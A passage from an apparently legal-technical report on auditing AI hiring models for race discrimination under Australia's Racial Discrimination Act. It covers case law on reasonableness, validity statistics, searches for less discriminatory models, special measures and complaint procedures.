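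Dialect would be a better test for some of those applicants, but it takes more work to prepare. *Designing speech technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English. It covers how to involve Aboriginal communities and avoid harming them, and does not measure bias in hiring. An auditor who wanted to repeat Hofmann's experiment with Aboriginal English would need similar help from Aboriginal communities. For example, "deadly" is high praise in Aboriginal English, and a tester who didn't know that could easily write two sentences that were meant to match but had opposite meanings.

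## Judging whether the requirement is reasonable

In the hiring example, the auditor now knows that 24% of one racial group and 40% of everyone else met the cut-off of 70, and may know which inputs caused the gap. The employer has breached section 9(1A) only if the cut-off is "not reasonable having regard to the circumstances of the case". The Act doesn't define "reasonable". Judges have mostly worked out its meaning in sex and disability discrimination cases, under laws with almost the same wording.

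### More than convenient, less than necessary

The standard test comes from *Secretary, Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade v Styles*, a 1989 sex discrimination case. Chief Justice Bowen and Justice Gummow held that a reasonable requirement must be more than convenient but need not be necessary. A court weighs the nature and extent of the discriminatory effect against the reasons for the requirement, and considers all the circumstances. The Federal Court of Australia used this test in *Australian Medical Council v Wilson*, the medical examination case, so the test also applies under the Act.

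Nearly any hiring model would count as reasonable if it only had to be convenient, because reading 10,000 applications by hand is slow. Requiring the model to be necessary would rule out almost all of them, since an employer could always hire more recruiters.

The extent of the effect can partly be measured by counting. If both groups in the example had advanced at the same rate, 384 group members would have gone through instead of 240, so the group lost 144 places. The nature of the effect depends on what people lost. In *Catholic Education Office v Clarke* (2004), about the deaf boy whose school would not promise a sign-language interpreter, the trial judge found that he would have received no effective education without one. Missing an interview for one job is less serious, unless the same model also screens applicants for most other employers in the industry.

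The test is objective, so neither an employer's sincere belief in its software nor a complainant's preference for another method determines whether the cut-off is reasonable.

### Cost, alternatives and other factors

Many of the relevant factors come from the High Court of Australia's *Waters v Public Transport Corporation*, the case about tram conductors. Peter Waters and nine other people with disabilities also complained about new "scratch tickets", which passengers had to buy from shops and mark themselves. Justice Brennan asked whether the requirement was appropriate and adapted to what the organisation was doing, and whether the organisation could have done it with a less discriminatory requirement, or none. In answering, he would consider effectiveness, efficiency, convenience and cost. Convenience therefore counts in a deployer's favour, but it isn't enough by itself.

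Other judges have considered industrial relations, policy objectives, health and safety, and the existence of competitors, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's guide. A company could therefore argue that it would lose good candidates to competitors if it hired slowly. An auditor should ask for evidence, such as how many people turned down the company's offers because they had already taken another job.

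In *Clarke*, the Federal Court of Australia confirmed that a reasonable alternative is relevant but does not by itself make a requirement unreasonable. Victoria's Court of Appeal had taken the same view a few months earlier in *State of Victoria v Schou*, where a member of the state parliament's Hansard staff wanted to work from home.

The Clarke family won because they had detailed evidence about a particular alternative. The boy had used sign language at a primary school run by the same Catholic office, which had secured part-time interpreters with a modest grant. His parents had offered money and help finding volunteers. Interpreters were scarce, but the judge thought it "far from impossible" to find some, and the plan allowed for note-taking if no interpreter was available. The school could not easily object that other pupils would want the same help, because he was the only profoundly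 deaf student it expected that year.

A complainant who says only that fairer models exist has a much weaker case than one who can name a model, show its results and say what it would cost. The trial judge in *Clarke* also accepted that courts should be somewhat hesitant to second-guess schools on matters where opinions differ. A deployer could ask for similar restraint, though this would be easier to justify for a university choosing students than for a company that had accepted a vendor's default settings.

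### Can a logical rule be unreasonable?

In the medical examination case, Justice Heerey said Siddiqui had to show that the quota was not "rational, logical and understandable". The idea came from a 1995 case about Dopking, a single serviceman who wanted help with the costs of buying a home off base. The Defence Department gave this help only to personnel with families. Justice Sheppard upheld the rule because it had a logical and understandable basis, although he accepted that there might have been other approaches.

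Justice Sackville, who had agreed with Heerey's reasons on this point, added a warning a year later in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (1997). The bank was cutting its retail positions by a quarter and making staff apply for the new ones. Applicants had to be able to start within four weeks, and only people who currently held a retail position could volunteer for redundancy. A union complained on behalf of women on extended leave to have or look after children.

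Sackville thought Sheppard had perhaps overstated the value of logic. He wrote that a decision may make sense given its assumptions, but that those assumptions "may overlook or discount the discriminatory impact of the decision". He treated a logical basis as an important, perhaps very important, factor that a court must still weigh against the discriminatory effect. He did not think Heerey had meant anything different.

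Suppose a hiring model predicts performance well but has an impact ratio of 0.60. Heerey would probably have accepted it, even if the employer could have used another method, because choosing the people most likely to do the job well is a rational way to fill a limited number of places. Sackville would have wanted to know more about the employer's assumptions. If the employer had assumed the most accurate model was the right one and never looked at its effect on racial groups, ranking people by merit would not be enough to justify the cut-off. But he might still have upheld it if a fairer model would have been much worse at finding suitable people.

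Sackville's approach fits the *Styles* test better, because a court would never need to weigh the discriminatory effect if a logical reason were always enough. Heerey quoted that test himself, but in a case with almost no discriminatory effect to weigh, so his words are a poor guide to a model with a ratio of 0.60. In *Clarke*, Sackville and Justice Stone cited both earlier judgments for the same principle, that the court does not ask whether the decision was correct.

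The court nevertheless set aside a ruling in the women's favour and sent the case back, because the commissioners had not properly considered the bank's promise of comparable jobs when the women returned. Justice Davies thought the commissioners had concluded that the four-week rule was unreasonable merely because an alternative was possible. He suggested that the same deadline for everyone might be fairer than letting managers make exceptions, which could be arbitrary. An employer could defend a fixed cut-off in the same way, by arguing that exceptions would bring back the favouritism it bought the software to avoid. An audit report should record the deployer's reasons for the requirement and answer each one.

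### Who has to prove it

Only the Racial Discrimination Act makes the complainant prove that a requirement is unreasonable; the federal sex, disability and age discrimination laws make the respondent prove that it is reasonable. The *Sex Discrimination Act 1984* also requires the court to consider how serious the disadvantage is, whether it could feasibly be overcome or reduced, and whether it is proportionate to the result sought. Parliament shifted the burden to the respondent in disability cases in 2009, five years after *Clarke*.

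The burden matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced. If nobody has ever checked whether high scorers do the job better, the employer would struggle to defend the cut-off in a sex discrimination case. In a race case, the complainant would have to show that the scores were a poor guide, using data that the employer and vendor hold. Under the High Court's 1959 decision in *Jones v Dunkel*, a court may infer that evidence a party fails to produce without explanation would not have helped that party. This inference can strengthen the complainant's case, but it can't replace missing proof.

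American employment law divides the question into three steps. The worker must first prove disparate impact, and the employer must then prove business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Congress wrote this version of the test into statute in 1991. The test developed from *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a power company that required a high school diploma and a satisfactory intelligence test score for jobs it had previously reserved for white workers.

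Australian courts weigh all of this together. An American worker could win by proving that a fairer model served the business just as well, but in Australia that would be only one factor. However, an Australian court could in principle find a requirement unreasonable because its effect was out of all proportion to its benefits, even if no good alternative existed.

### What to ask about the model

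The auditor should start with what the model predicts. In their work on British law, Sargeant and Magnusson argue for checking whether both a model's inputs and the outcome it is trained to predict are legitimate. The wage tool in *Nojin v Commonwealth of Australia* is a cautionary example because it tested competencies that often had little to do with people's work.

Suppose a hiring model predicts who will stay for a year. If one manager treats members of a racial group badly, they will tend to leave early, and the model may then give lower scores to applicants who resemble them. Manager ratings can have a similar problem. The auditor could compare ratings with something less dependent on opinion, such as error counts in a data-entry job. If group members get lower ratings than colleagues who make the same number of errors, the ratings are a bad target for a model to predict.

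The next consideration is validity, which means how well the scores predict job performance. A common measure is the correlation between scores and later performance, which is 0 if they have no straight-line relationship and 1 if performance rises exactly in line with the scores. Suppose the vendor found a correlation of 0.30 among 5,000 American employees, and the employer finds 0.15 among 100 people it hired in Australia. The 95% confidence interval for the Australian figure is about −0.05 to 0.34. This range includes both 0.30 and 0, so the Australian result is consistent with the vendor's claim and also with a model that doesn't predict performance.

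The deployer could fairly object that the Australian figure is too low, because everyone it hired had scored at least 70. With the low scorers missing, there is less variation in the scores and the correlation looks weaker. If $r$ is the correlation among the people hired, and $u$ is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired, a standard correction is

$$r_{\text{all}}=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}.$$

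If all applicants' scores are twice as spread out as those of the people hired, the correction raises a correlation of 0.15 to 0.29. It assumes that performance rises steadily with the score, including among people the employer never hired, and it does not fix the small sample.

A model may also be valid overall but not for a particular group. The auditor can look at people who scored just above the cut-off, say from 70 to 74. If 85% of the group's members in that range turn out suitable, compared with 70% of the others, the scores underrate the group. Some group members who scored 69 would then be better prospects than other applicants who scored 71. This would be strong evidence for a complainant, because the employer would be turning away better candidates as well as treating the group unequally.

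Overseas qualifications need separate attention. In the medical examination case, Heerey cited a Canadian ruling on graduates of Polish medical schools, who had to compete for 24 internships in Ontario while graduates of accredited schools had 600. The Ontario court upheld the arrangement, partly because provincial authorities did not know or monitor the Polish system. A deployer might make the same argument about degrees that are rare in its model's training data. But Ontario relied on a careful process of assessing medical schools, whereas a model may give a Polish degree a low score simply because the data included too few Polish graduates.

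The cut-off needs its own justification. Sargeant and Magnusson describe an automated decision as a choice of whichever action has the highest expected benefit. Suppose that advancing a suitable person is worth $b$ to the employer, advancing an unsuitable one costs it $c$, and $p$ is the chance that an applicant is suitable. Advancing the applicant pays off if $pb>(1-p)c$, or

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

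If a score of 70 means a 70% chance of being suitable, a cut-off of 70 makes sense only if $c$ is about 2.3 times $b$, meaning that a wasted interview costs the employer more than twice what it gains by interviewing a suitable person. That might be true of a week-long assessment centre but is hard to believe of a half-hour phone call. The employer may have a better explanation, such as having room for only 3,840 people in the next round, and the auditor should check whether that limit was real.

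Finally, the auditor should find out what the deployer checked before relying on the vendor. An employer that checked nothing will have little evidence for its reasons, although the test is objective, so its model might still be reasonable. In *Clarke*, one of the school's arguments was that the boy should learn to manage without an interpreter. The trial judge rejected this because any adult should have known that suddenly withdrawing sign language would distress him. A court could likewise decide that any large employer should have known to ask how a hiring model treated different racial groups.

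The useful evidence is the vendor's validation study, details of the software version tested and the people who took part, and the results for each group at the employer's own cut-off. A general assurance that the software is unbiased adds very little.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can usually combine the same inputs into a score in many ways. Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues argued that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They wanted American law to require companies to make a reasonable search for such a model.

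A simple search could go like this:

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor and the deployer agree on the outcome to predict, the number of people to advance and the lowest acceptable precision.
2. They divide the records of past applicants at random into a training set, a comparison set and a final test set.
3. They train several hundred models on the training set, varying the inputs, the settings and the random starting point.
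4. They run each model on the comparison set, adjust its cut-off so that the agreed number of people advance, and calculate the precision and the impact ratio.
5. They discard models that fall below the minimum precision or create a new gap for another racial group, and choose the one with the highest impact ratio from the rest.
6. They run the chosen model once on the final test set, and report those results.

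The auditor needs group labels to compare the models, but the models themselves never receive race. Another approach is to make the gap part of the training. The training procedure then minimises

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{gap in selection rates},$$

and a larger $\lambda$ makes it accept more error in return for a smaller gap. This usually takes fewer attempts than training models at random. It also uses applicants' race to shape the scoring formula, which makes a complaint of direct discrimination more likely.

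The final test set guards against choosing a model that looked fair only by luck. Suppose that 200 models all have a true impact ratio of 0.60, and the auditor tests each on a different sample the size of the hiring example. The best of them would typically appear to have a ratio of about 0.70. Testing all the models on the same applicants reduces this problem, because the errors in their measured ratios overlap, but does not remove it. A company that keeps testing models until one looks fair may find that it isn't fair when real people apply. In *D-hacking* (2024), Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall warned about choosing models this way.

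Failing to find a less discriminatory alternative doesn't prove that none exists. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a method that can sometimes give a definite answer. For simple models that add up weighted inputs, it either finds a less discriminatory alternative that meets the lender's performance standards or certifies that there isn't one. The certificate applies only to that type of model and the data used, so a less discriminatory alternative might still exist among other types of model.

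Somebody must also decide how much accuracy the deployer should give up. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas concluded in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025) that a purely numerical definition would not work and that the law would need some standard of reasonableness, which Australian courts already have.

A more basic difficulty is that an alternative model will advance some people whom the old one rejected, and the employer has no outcomes for them. Its estimate of the new model's precision therefore depends partly on guesswork. The employer can improve the estimate by interviewing a random sample of people who scored below the cut-off, without telling interviewers their scores.

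A vendor that looks for fairer models can still miss problems, as pymetrics did with some of its hiring models. A complainant usually can't look for fairer models, because training them requires the employer's data and often the vendor's code.

### A second model for the hiring example

Suppose that the employer does run a search and finds a second model. It advances the same number of people, with these results:

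| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Group members who advance | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |
| Others who advance | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) | 3,510 of 9,000 (39%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 80% | 79% |
| Suitable people among the 3,840 who advance | 3,072 | About 3,034 |

The second model gives the group 90 of the 144 places it was missing, but about 38 fewer suitable people advance. The group still does worse than everyone else, by more than chance would explain. Would it be reasonable for the employer to keep the first model?

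The employer's best argument is that the people the first model advances are more likely to be suitable than those the second advances, and choosing people on merit was enough for the court in the medical examination case. Switching would also mean paying the vendor, retraining recruiters and relying on a model that has never been used on real applicants. The complainant has to prove that keeping the first model is unreasonable, and cannot do that just by pointing to the second.

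The employer could also argue that the second model is unfair to other applicants. Suppose that precision among the others stays at 80%, so that the whole loss falls within the group. Then 62% of suitable people outside the group would advance (2,808 of 4,500), compared with 75% of suitable people in the group (about 226 of 300). Under the first model, 64% of each would advance. An employer that cares about giving equally suitable people the same chance has a principled reason to prefer the first model.

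The complainant could question the number 300. If past managers underrated the group, more of its members were suitable than the records show, and the extra 90 may include many of them. The difference in precision may not be real either. With 3,840 people, each precision figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. (Because the two models would advance many of the same people, the auditor should test the difference directly, which gives a more exact answer than comparing the margins.)

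Even if the difference is real, the employer can make up for it cheaply. If two-thirds of the people just below the second model's cut-off are suitable, interviewing about 58 of them would replace the 38 suitable people that model lost. At $200 an interview, that would add $11,600 to the $768,000 the employer already spends on this round. The employer would still choose whom to hire after the interviews, so an unsuitable person the model selects for interview would not necessarily get a job.

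On these figures, the answer to Brennan's second question favours the complainant, because the employer could fill its next round almost as well with a much less discriminatory requirement. Sackville's warning also applies. Keeping the first model is logical if only precision matters, but it means treating 90 lost opportunities for one racial group as less important than a 1% improvement that the employer could buy for $11,600.

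The complainant has the better case once the employer knows about the second model and has tested it properly. Before then, the employer could say that nobody had shown it a workable alternative, and a court might well find the first model reasonable. Even after the audit, a judge who relied on Heerey's words alone could still side with the employer.

Different facts could easily reverse the result. If precision fell to 70%, the second model would advance 384 fewer suitable people, and replacing them would take about 576 extra interviews. If the model alone decided who could fly a plane, even a one-point loss in precision might be too much. If the second model were as precise as the first, the employer would have little to rely on except the cost of changing models.

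## Changing the model without creating direct discrimination

Switching to the second model would advance 90 more members of the racial group and 90 fewer other applicants. Someone who missed out could complain that the employer had changed its model because of race. Section 9(1) prohibits a "preference" based on race as well as an exclusion, so an employer trying to fix indirect discrimination could commit direct discrimination.

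A good motive may not be enough to avoid direct discrimination. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Position in Australia*, most of the judges in *Gerhardy v Brown* (1985), a High Court case about Aboriginal land rights, thought that a law defining rights partly by race was discriminatory whatever its content. Justice Brennan said that section 9(1) prohibits any race-based distinction that denies formal equality, meaning the same rule for everyone. The only exception he saw was the Act's provision for special measures, which are steps taken to advance a disadvantaged racial group.

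Many corrections don't need that exception, because they apply the same rule to every applicant.

### Where race enters the correction

No Australian court has ruled on any of these corrections to a hiring model, so the last column is a prediction based on the wording of the Act and on cases about other issues.

| Correction | How it uses race | Probable position under section 9(1) |
|---|---|---|
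| Dropping or replacing an input | To find the problem | Lawful if the remaining inputs suit the job |
| Lowering the cut-off for everyone | To find the problem | Lawful |
| Collecting better data | Perhaps to decide whom to invite into a study | Lawful if taking part gives nobody an advantage |
| Testing models with group labels | To measure results | Lawful |
| Training a model with group labels | To shape the formula, which then ignores race | Probably lawful, but open to challenge |
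| Setting different cut-offs by group | To decide individual outcomes | Unlawful unless it is a special measure |

Dropping an input is usually safe. If the employer stops giving points for living in the south, southern applicants of every race lose those points. Adding a replacement input needs more care. If the employer started giving points for speaking Vietnamese solely to advance Vietnamese applicants, in a job that never uses the language, that input would be a pretext for race. The employer should record how each new input relates to the work.

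Lowering the cut-off for everyone is the easiest correction to defend, but it can be expensive. Suppose 160 group members and 1,800 others scored from 65 to 69. With a cut-off of 65, 400 of the 1,000 group members and 5,400 of the 9,000 others would advance. The impact ratio would rise only from 0.60 to 0.67, and the employer would pay for 1,960 more interviews, or $392,000 at $200 each.

Better data can improve a model without changing anybody's result in the current intake. For example, the employer could invite extra members of a small group to take part in a validation study. Interviewing rejected applicants to see whether the model underrated them is different, because an interview could lead to a job. Interviewing only group members would give them a second chance that nobody else got. Interviewing a random sample of all 6,160 rejected applicants would avoid this. About 12% of the sample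 would be group members, so the employer would have to interview roughly 800 people to include 100 of them.

Using group labels to test a model should also be lawful, because measuring each group's results doesn't change them. Sargeant and Magnusson note that British law has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic. They found no British legal guidance on using protected characteristics in automated decisions, and recommend considering the effects carefully before including them.

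The legal position is less certain if the employer produces its second model by training it to reduce the gap in selection rates between racial groups. The finished model would give identical applications identical scores, but its designers would have chosen the formula partly "by reference to" race, and Justice Weinberg read "based on" to mean "by reference to" in the Macedonian teachers' case. An applicant who passed under the old formula but failed under the new one could rely on that reading to claim direct discrimination.

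The employer would answer that section 9(1) also requires an impairment of somebody's equal enjoyment of a right. Nobody has a right to keep the old formula, and the new one applies to everyone in the same way. This is probably the better view, particularly if the old formula relied on an input that had little to do with the job. The argument would be much weaker if the designers had kept adjusting the formula until it produced a racial quota.

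Setting a different cut-off for the group, however, is a distinction based on race. If group members need 65 and everyone else needs 70, two applicants who both score 67 get different results because of their race. Even if the employer has evidence that the model underrates the group, so that a member who scores 65 is as likely to be suitable as anyone else who scores 70, that would only make the distinction more accurate. Under Brennan's reading of section 9(1), the employer would still need the exception.

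### Special measures

Under section 8(1), Part II of the Act, including the employment rules in section 15, does not apply to special measures covered by article 1(4) of the Convention. An employer would also have to check state discrimination laws, which are separate.

Article 1(4) covers measures taken "for the sole purpose of securing adequate advancement" of racial groups or individuals who need protection to enjoy their rights equally. The measures must not lead to separate rights for different racial groups, and they must end once they have achieved their objectives.

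*Gerhardy v Brown* was the High Court's first case on this exception. A South Australian law gave the Pitjantjatjara people title to a large area in the north-west of the state and made it an offence for anyone else to enter without a permit. Robert Brown, an Aboriginal man who was not Pitjantjatjara, entered without one. The Court held that the law discriminated by race but was a special measure.

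The Australian Human Rights Commission finds five conditions in Brennan's judgment:

1. The measure confers a benefit on some or all members of a class.
2. Membership of the class is based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin.
3. The sole purpose is to secure the beneficiaries' adequate advancement, so that they can enjoy human rights equally with others.
4. The beneficiaries need the protection in order to enjoy those rights equally.
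5. The measure has not yet achieved its objectives.

Brennan listed the first four together and discussed the duty to stop separately. He also thought the beneficiaries' wishes were very important, "perhaps essential", because giving people a benefit they don't want impairs their dignity.

The High Court of Australia returned to that idea in *Maloney v The Queen* (2013). Joan Maloney, an Indigenous resident of Palm Island in Queensland, was fined $150 for having bourbon and rum in a public place, where the island's rules allowed only limited amounts of weaker beer. Five of the six judges thought these rules gave the island's overwhelmingly Aboriginal residents a more limited right to own property than other people. But all six held that the rules were a special measure to protect the community from alcohol abuse and violence.

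Maloney had argued that the government needed to consult the community and get its consent. She relied partly on a 2009 recommendation by the United Nations committee on racial discrimination. Chief Justice French said that later opinions of expert bodies could not add a requirement to the treaty's text. But he accepted that, without genuine consultation, a court might conclude that a measure was not reasonably capable of being suited to its purpose. Justice Hayne gave consultation less weight, saying that at most it might help show that a law met the criteria.

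An employer doesn't have to consult a racial group before giving it a lower cut-off, but it would be wise to. Some members may object because colleagues could assume that everyone from the group was hired with a lower score. An employer that didn't consult the group would have little evidence that the lower cut-off advanced its members.

### Could a lower cut-off for one group qualify?

Suppose the employer keeps the first model, lowers the cut-off to 65 for members of the group, and leaves it at 70 for everyone else. Another 160 group members advance, so both selection rates are 40%. The extra interviews cost $32,000, and no other applicant loses a place. But the 1,800 applicants outside the group who scored from 65 to 69 don't advance, and they can show that group members with the same scores did.

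The first two conditions are fairly easy to meet, since an interview is a benefit and race defines who gets it. The employer would have to ask applicants whether they belong to the group, because guesses based on surnames and suburbs would give the lower cut-off to some people outside the group and deny it to some members.

The sole purpose condition is harder. *Jacomb v Australian Municipal Administrative Clerical and Services Union* (2004), a sex discrimination case in the Federal Court of Australia, is a useful comparison. A union had reserved half of the 68 elected places at its state conference for women. Women made up nearly half of the whole branch, but William Jacomb objected that they were only about 12% of his division. Justice Crennan dismissed his claim. She considered whether the union could reasonably conclude that the rules would further equality, and it didn't matter that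 the quotas were inflexible.

The union also hoped to attract more female members, but this did not disqualify its measure, because the Sex Discrimination Act allows a special measure to have several purposes. The Racial Discrimination Act does not allow this, so an employer that lowered the cut-off partly to avoid being sued, or to impress clients with its diversity figures, could lose the protection of section 8(1).

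In *Gerhardy*, Justice Deane asked whether a measure was "really and not colourably or fancifully" explained by its stated purpose, and whether it could reasonably be considered suited to that purpose. Under this test, the employer could argue that although it runs the hiring process as a whole to fill jobs, the lower cut-off exists only to advance the group. It should be able to support this with records from the time of the decision.

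The employer would need more than the gap in its own figures to show that the group needs the protection. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guidelines to understanding ‘Special measures’ in the Racial Discrimination Act 1975 (Cth)* (2011), which are not binding, call for recent and reliable data on the disadvantage and a clear link between the disadvantage and the measure. In *Bruch v Commonwealth* (2002), a non-Indigenous student complained that he could not get the rent assistance available under ABSTUDY. Federal Magistrate McInnis held that ABSTUDY was a special measure, necessary to improve Indigenous participation in education. By contrast, selection rates of 24% and 40% under one model may show only that the model is faulty. If the group does well with other employers, the obvious remedy is to repair the model.

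In *Maloney*, Hayne thought a measure might not be "adequate" if another could achieve the same goal to the same extent while restricting the rights of the group it was meant to help less. His test suits a liquor ban better than a lower cut-off, which doesn't restrict the group at all. The Australian Human Rights Commission asks more broadly whether a measure is the least restrictive way to achieve its aim. The second model is a serious problem for the employer because it gives the group 90 more places with a single cut-off. The employer could reply that a ratio of 0.85 is still short of equality.

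It is also uncertain how far a court would defer to a private employer's judgment. *Gerhardy*, *Bruch* and *Maloney* all concerned governments. In *Maloney*, French reasoned that courts have a limited role in reviewing political assessments by parliaments and governments, and a company can't claim the status of either. *Jacomb* suggests that a private organisation may get some latitude, but it was decided under a different Act.

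The exception also wouldn't protect everything the employer attached to the lower cut-off. In *Vanstone v Clark*, the 2005 appeal about officials of the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission, Justice Weinberg rejected the idea that a special measure protects every disadvantage connected with it. If the employer put people who scored from 65 to 69 on a longer probation, those people could challenge the probation separately.

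Finally, the employer must stop using the lower cut-off when it has achieved its aim. It doesn't need to fix an end date in advance, because the judges in *Gerhardy* rejected the argument that special measures had to be temporary from the start. But it needs a way to tell when it has met the aim. Equal selection rates can't show this if the lower cut-off makes them equal. After each intake, the employer should calculate what share of the group would have advanced with a cut-off of 70. If 39% would have advanced anyway, compared with 40% of the others, the employer has little justification left for a separate rule.

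The case for a special measure is weak while the employer has a good alternative that treats everyone alike. The case would be much stronger if the employer had already tried neutral corrections, had evidence of disadvantage across the industry, and had the support of an organisation representing the group. Even then, the employer should get legal advice before using separate cut-offs, because it would be relying on an untested argument to defend an openly racial distinction.

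The Act probably doesn't require separate thresholds. In *Fisher v Commonwealth of Australia* (2023), an Aboriginal man argued in the Federal Court of Australia that he should qualify for the age pension at 64 instead of 67. An Indigenous man aged 65 could expect to live another 15.8 years, compared with 19.0 for a non-Indigenous man. The Full Court held that the pension age did not limit his right to the pension within the meaning of section 10. Section 10 concerns laws, not employers, but the decision offers little support to a job applicant seeking a lower cut-off under section 9(1A).

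### Checking the model again after the change

A correction can move the problem to another racial group. Suppose the 9,000 other applicants include 500 people from a recently arrived migrant community. The first model advanced 200 of them, or 40%, but the second advances only 120, or 24%. The second model's overall ratio is still 0.85, because gains among the rest of the 9,000 offset the loss. The employer would have closed most of the original gap but created a new one of the same size.

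An average can also hide worse outcomes for people who belong to more than one protected group. If the second model advances 210 of the racial group's 500 men (42%) and 120 of its 500 women (24%), the men now do slightly better than applicants outside the group, but the women's rate is no better than the group's original average.

It is unclear whether one of these women could rely on results for women alone in a race claim. Section 9(1A) refers to impairment of a right enjoyed by "persons of the same race", not "all persons". In *Maloney*, the High Court of Australia considered similar wording in section 10, and Justice Hayne held that a law need not affect every member of a race. A woman in this position could use the same reasoning, though section 10 serves a different purpose. She might also have a claim under the Sex Discrimination Act.

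Recent evidence gives little reason to assume that a correction will keep working in real use. In the 2026 study of pymetrics, some of the vendor's models had an adverse impact even though the vendor had tried to remove bias before releasing them. Some may have been unfair from the start, and others may have become unfair when different people applied. An instruction not to discriminate can also stop working when the prompt changes, as it did in Karvonen's 2025 experiments. Those experiments did not involve deployed systems, but an employer could easily make the same kind of change by rewriting a job description.

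Retraining can also bring back the original fault. If the employer removes biased manager ratings from the training data but the vendor adds new ratings from the same managers a year later, the next version may learn the same pattern. The employer should therefore repeat the audit at regular intervals and after any change to the model, the prompt, the cut-off or the kind of job.

Checking too often can be misleading when a group is small. If the true selection rate is 33% and 100 group members apply each month, the monthly rate will usually fall between 24% and 42% by chance. With 400 applicants, the range narrows to about 28% to 38%. The employer should decide beforehand how many applications to combine and which result would make it suspend the model, or it may be tempted to explain away each bad month.

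To find out why a ratio has changed, the employer can keep the old version and run recent applications through it. Suppose the ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.70 after an update. If the old version gives the same applicants a ratio of 0.84 with the same number of places, the update probably caused most of the fall. If the old version also gives 0.70, the cause is more likely to be a change in who is applying, and going back to the old version won't raise the ratio.

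## From an audit finding to a legal claim, and how other countries compel audits

If an audit gives the employer in the hiring example good reason to think its model breaches section 9(1A), but the employer refuses to change it, neither the auditor nor the Commission can order the change. An applicant who missed out has to complain, try to settle and, if that fails, go to court.

### Complaining to the Commission

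A separate statute, the Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986, sets out the complaint procedure. A complaint must come from a "person aggrieved" or someone acting for them, and it must be reasonably arguable that the conduct was unlawful. An audit with a clearly stated requirement, an impact ratio of 0.60 and evidence of a workable alternative would greatly help a complainant show this. The Commission's President can end a complaint about events more than 24 months old, so a slow audit can use up much of the available time.

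The Commission's staff then try conciliation, which means helping the two sides negotiate a settlement. The Commission cannot decide whether anyone broke the law, as it explained in its *AHRC Submission to Racism against First Peoples inquiry*, written for a Senate inquiry announced in March 2026. Conciliation is free and confidential, and it can lead to compensation, an apology or a change of policy. A complainant could ask the employer to agree to an independent audit of every new version of the model. But because conciliation is confidential, the other rejected applicants may never hear about the settlement.

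The President can require people to hand over information relevant to a complaint, which could include the model's settings or the vendor's validation study. This is one of the few ways an applicant might get such records without suing.

A complaint to the Australian Human Rights Commission may take a long time to resolve. The Commission received 523 complaints under the Act in 2025, up from 300 in 2017. Its total workload is about 30% higher than before the pandemic, without a matching increase in funding. The Commission reports that delays deter some people from complaining and lead others to withdraw. Delay is especially harmful in a case about software because the employer may replace the model in the meantime and lose the old version. The complainant should therefore ask the employer at the start to keep the model, the scores and the change log.

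If conciliation fails, the President terminates the complaint, and the complainant has 60 days to apply to the Federal Court or the Federal Circuit and Family Court. The complainant needs the court's permission unless the President terminated the complaint for certain reasons, such as conciliation having no reasonable prospect of success. The court case must concern the same discrimination as the complaint, or substantially the same acts. If the complaint was only about the cut-off of 70, and the auditor later finds that many group members gave up during the video interview, it may be too late to add that.

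Most complaints never reach court, and no Australian court appears to have decided whether an AI system discriminated against anyone. The class action over child protection tools in New South Wales comes closest, but Justice Owens's 2026 ruling was about what the families could plead.

### When the audit has no complainant

In the hiring example, 760 members of the group scored below 70. Any of them could complain, but they probably don't know that a model scored them, and they don't know how other applicants scored. The auditor knows both but may be unable to tell them. People who disclosed their race for an audit did not necessarily agree to be contacted about a legal claim, and the auditor's contract with the employer will usually forbid contacting them.

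Some of the best ways to protect privacy make this harder. If another organisation matched the applicants to its own records and returned only totals, the auditor can prove that 760 group members failed but cannot name any of them. A test with made-up CVs involves no real applicants. An auditor who wants the results to be usable in a complaint should ask applicants at the start whether someone may contact them about the findings.

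Applicants also have little financial reason to sue alone. Suppose the job pays $80,000 in its first year and the employer hires one in 20 of the people who advance. The group missed 144 places, but nobody knows which of its members would have got them. Averaged over the 760 who were rejected, the expected loss of first-year pay in dollars is

$$\frac{144}{760}\times\frac{1}{20}\times 80{,}000\approx 758.$$

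No sensible person would hire a statistician to recover $758. Across the whole group, though, the loss is about $576,000. (Courts can compensate people for losing a chance, but it's untested whether one would accept an average like this. It also leaves out hurt feelings.)

A person or a union can lodge a representative complaint on behalf of a class if the members' complaints are all against the same respondent, arise from similar or related circumstances and raise a substantial common issue. The complaint need not name the members. Since late 2022, a representative body that lodged the complaint has also been able to take it to court. A Federal Court class action needs at least seven people with claims.

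A single cut-off suits this procedure because whether it was reasonable to require a score of 70 is the same question for all 760 people. But there is hardly any precedent in employment. Of the 40 representative complaints that lawyers lodged for First Peoples under the Act between 2017 and 2025, the Australian Human Rights Commission counted only one about employment. Most were about government laws, practices or policies, and many of these were not suited to conciliation.

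### Remedies and costs

A court that finds unlawful discrimination can declare that it happened, order the respondent not to repeat it, and award damages. It can also order the respondent to hire someone or take any other reasonable step to make up for the loss. For a hiring model, this might mean reassessing the rejected applicants by another method. It is less clear that a court would tell an employer which model to use next, because judges have been reluctant to choose between competing policies.

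Losing parties in Australian courts usually pay the winner's legal costs, which could ruin an ordinary person who sued a large company. The Australian Human Rights Commission Amendment (Costs Protection) Act 2024 changed this for discrimination cases begun since October 2024. Complainants now generally recover their costs from the respondent if they win on any ground, and generally don't pay the respondent's costs if they lose.

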